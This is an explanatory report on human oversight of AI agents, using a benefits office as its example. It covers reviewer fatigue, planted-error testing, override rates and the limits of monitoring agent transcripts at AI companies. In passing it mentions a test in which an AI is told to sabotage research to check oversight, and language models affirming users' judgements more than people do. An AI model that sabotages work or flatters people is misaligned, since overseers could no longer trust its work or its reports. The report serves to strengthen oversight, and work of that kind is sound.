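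Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about automated plants by adding a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's approval. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour confident plans that are easy to skim, and later overseers will find them even harder to scrutinise. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, not as something observed in a deployed system.

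The evidence cited for the decline itself is suggestive but indirect. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found fewer growths than they had before they began using it. Both studies looked at people using AI to do a task, not supervising an agent, and brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the ability to spot a wrongful refusal. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial also found no loss of skill. Still, the worry is plausible enough to justify precautions, especially cheap ones.

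### Five precautions

Reviewers can read the claim and record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't anchor theirs. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance. They also note early evidence that people may dislike such designs.

If this precaution adds 5 minutes to each review, the office needs 3,000 hours a month and 22 people. It could instead apply the precaution to a random tenth of cases. That would add 100 hours a month, which is exactly what 15 people have left after 2,000 hours of ordinary reviews.

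Under *batch review*, the agent completes a logical unit of work and presents it all for review together. A reviewer would see every proposed change to one family's benefits at once, instead of approving a dozen changes separately. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single prompts, which suggests that reviewers think more about larger units. The agent must hold the changes until the reviewer has finished, or they will take effect before the review is complete.

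Rotation moves people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. It has some experimental support. In a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, people who temporarily did an automated task by hand later detected more of the automation's failures.

Practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills people need to review its work. The Polish doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, so if AI caused their decline, occasional unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better, but the colonoscopy studies didn't test it.

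Whoever approves a decision should not benefit from approving it. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on clearing the backlog shouldn't sign off refusals. This advice is based mainly on reasoning about incentives, but the EDPS reports that professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending study tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

### Would better tools be enough?

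Mitchell and colleagues only partly agree with the objection that better tools, such as clearer explanations, visible reasoning and richer logs, will solve these problems. Batch review is itself a tool, but they argue that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that using them requires abilities that people are losing. No interface can make up for an eight-hour shift of approvals or give an unqualified reviewer the right expertise.

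The argument that better tooling is not enough holds for tools that inform a reviewer. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments, for instance, a better display made people faster and more confident but no more accurate. The argument is weaker for tools that make decisions in the reviewer's place, such as a permission classifier that catches more dangerous commands than people do. Better tooling may be enough for the actions such a tool handles well.

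Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture argues in a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute that AI has to be part of human oversight, because a large business may run hundreds of models that together produce more information than a whole department can read. One of his clients, an insurer, uses separate AI systems to help staff judge whether its AI claims agent has understood a customer. Accenture sells this kind of advice, and Shah gives no error rates. But Johann Laux, who studies oversight at the institute, agrees that people can't follow fast agents without technical help. He compares the result to "a hall of mirrors", in which overseers see technology everywhere they look.

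### What overseers say about the work

Two design studies asked overseers what the job was like. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or focus on borderline cases.

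In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the term it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first.

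After two months, the researchers changed the interface. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and a page for sharing interesting ones gave them a sense of community. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, but the tutors were still unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing connection between an overseer's corrections and the system's later behaviour.

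Both studies measured how people experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, and making a job more enjoyable doesn't always make it safer. Tutors used the filter to find the most stimulating conversations, but the dull ones may contain just as many mistakes. The benefits office could let reviewers choose some of their cases and assign them the rest at random. Each month, it could also tell them what happened to the cases they stopped.

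### Testing with planted errors

The office can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them.

The office would invent claims, each with a known error in the agent's proposed decision, and mix them into the ordinary queue. Reviewers should know that the office does this, but not which claims are invented. Suppose they catch 35 of 50 planted errors in a month, a detection rate of 70%. With only 50 errors, chance matters, and the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If they caught 140 of 200, the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

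If the agent makes 120 real errors in 12,000 cases and reviewers catch 70% of them, 36 wrong decisions reach claimants. Across the wider interval, the number could be between 23 and 53. The office can then decide whether to accept that or spend more on reviewers.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 10 psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers.

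Human reviewers may also find omissions hard to spot, so a benefits office should plant some, such as a case in which the agent never considered a disability supplement. It can base other planted errors on decisions that claimants successfully appealed.

The office must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every claim will catch all 50 planted errors. A second person could re-examine a sample of the rejected claims without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

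Planted errors can also show whether a new tool helps. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors in the same AI-written paper, which contained 36 planted ones. Only some of the researchers had an AI audit tool. The office could divide its reviewers in the same way before buying software for all of them.

### Why override rates mislead

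Counting how often reviewers overrule the agent is much easier than planting errors, but an override rate, like an approval rate, means little unless someone knows how often the agent is wrong. Reviewers who overrule 1% of decisions may be catching every error if the agent is wrong 1% of the time, but they are missing at least four in five errors if it is wrong 5% of the time.

An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS sees this as a reason to question whether officers used their own judgement, though the figure alone isn't enough to tell.

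A falling override rate can mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have given up, and review times can help show which. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Planting errors is a more direct test, since a tired team will miss more of them, which need not happen if the agent has improved.

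This monitoring can turn into surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse the data to judge individual performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are rewarded for meeting it. Reviewers who know that the office tracks review times can leave a file open without reading it. If their pay depends on catching planted errors, they may learn to recognise the invented claimants and read real claims less carefully.

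The office can reduce these risks by reporting results for the whole team and using them to schedule breaks, rotation or training. Individual scores would be unreliable anyway, because each of the 15 reviewers would see only three or four of the 50 planted errors.

### Oversight above the individual

A reviewer can stop a wrongful refusal but can't decide whether an agent should be refusing claims at all. Green's proposal would require the benefits office to justify using an agent, show that its reviewers can catch the agent's errors, and win public approval before deploying it. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment.

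Showing evidence is the most demanding requirement. Laux says in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that a company can hand an employee two sheets of paper about bias and tick a box to say it has instructed them. Someone has to test the employee afterwards to know whether the instructions work. He accepts that testing every policy is slow and expensive. For the benefits office, a trial with 200 planted errors would take about 33 hours of reviewers' time, plus the work of creating the cases, which is modest compared with 2,000 hours a month.

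Laux has also proposed designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail or act in their own interest, an approach he calls *institutionalised distrust*. It includes fixed terms for people in supervisory roles, decisions by more than one person, a right to challenge decisions in court, and published test results. An organisation would also have to disclose whether its human oversight is genuine or symbolic.

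Outside auditors can check whether human control works, but their checks help only if someone has to act on the findings. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Appeals give claimants a remedy and reveal errors that the office's reviewers missed. But they don't reveal every error, because people who are ill, afraid or unable to read the letter may not appeal, and people who are overpaid rarely complain. The office should therefore also re-examine a random sample of closed cases. EDPS adds that sampling should cover different groups of people and increase where the risk is higher or the system is less confident. Even then, sampling finds errors only after they have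 affected someone, and it doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled.

*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that most discussion of oversight focuses too narrowly on one person and one machine. On its relational account, reviewers' expertise comes from their dealings with colleagues who question their judgement, developers who can explain and change the system, and the people their decisions affect. A convincing AI answer can weaken these relationships by making a reviewer less likely to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

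This is a theory of what makes oversight good, and it doesn't test whether closer relationships lead to fewer errors. But it fits the experience of the tutors, who had shared anonymised conversations privately before anyone built them a page for it. The benefits office could apply this by holding a weekly meeting about difficult cases, attended by a developer who can change the agent and sometimes by people who have claimed benefits.

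When people share responsibility for oversight, each may leave the job to someone else. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk between two overseers when they applied their oversight template to a hiring system. The office should write down who reviews individual cases, who looks for patterns across them, and who can suspend the agent.

### When nobody can keep up

Some systems produce far more than people can review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers are giving more of their own research to agents. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time. Its automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review at most about 0.0001% of what the agents do.

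At 10 minutes each, reading every flagged transcript would take about 500 full-time reviewers. Monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, so reading every transcript, flagged or not, would take at least 250,000 reviewers. Long transcripts would probably need more than 10 minutes, so both figures are likely too low. No company could have people read everything, but how far it goes beyond 50 flagged transcripts a week depends partly on how much it spends.

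Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight isn't achievable. An organisation has four main options.

An organisation can slow the system to a pace that people can match. Fifteen reviewers can handle 12,600 cases a month, so the benefits office could cap the agent's proposals at that number. Claimants would then wait longer for a decision, which is a harm in itself. AI companies that slow their systems also risk falling behind competitors. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a company that removes the wait can move much faster than one that keeps it.

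Narrowing the task is often better. The benefits agent could grant simple claims and collect documents but leave every possible refusal to a caseworker, who would decide the claim without seeing a recommendation from the agent. The office would save less money, but the agent could no longer wrongly refuse anyone.

An organisation can also rely on automated controls openly, by stating that no person reviews these actions, publishing the controls' miss and false alarm rates, and naming someone accountable for them. This is more honest than employing a reviewer who has six seconds per case, and safer if the controls catch more than that reviewer would. It isn't always lawful, because data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. The controls also need continued testing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes telling an AI system to sabotage research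 in a controlled setting and measuring how often the company's oversight catches the sabotage, but cautions that this doesn't quite measure the oversight a company achieves in practice.

The remaining option is not to deploy the system, which is right when the controls can't meet the organisation's standard and narrowing the system's task would defeat its purpose. The EDPS also recommends this for systems that conflict with fundamental rights, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, because a reviewer can't correct a fault in the system's purpose. In other cases, before rejecting a system, the organisation should test the people who would do the work instead, since they may also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.
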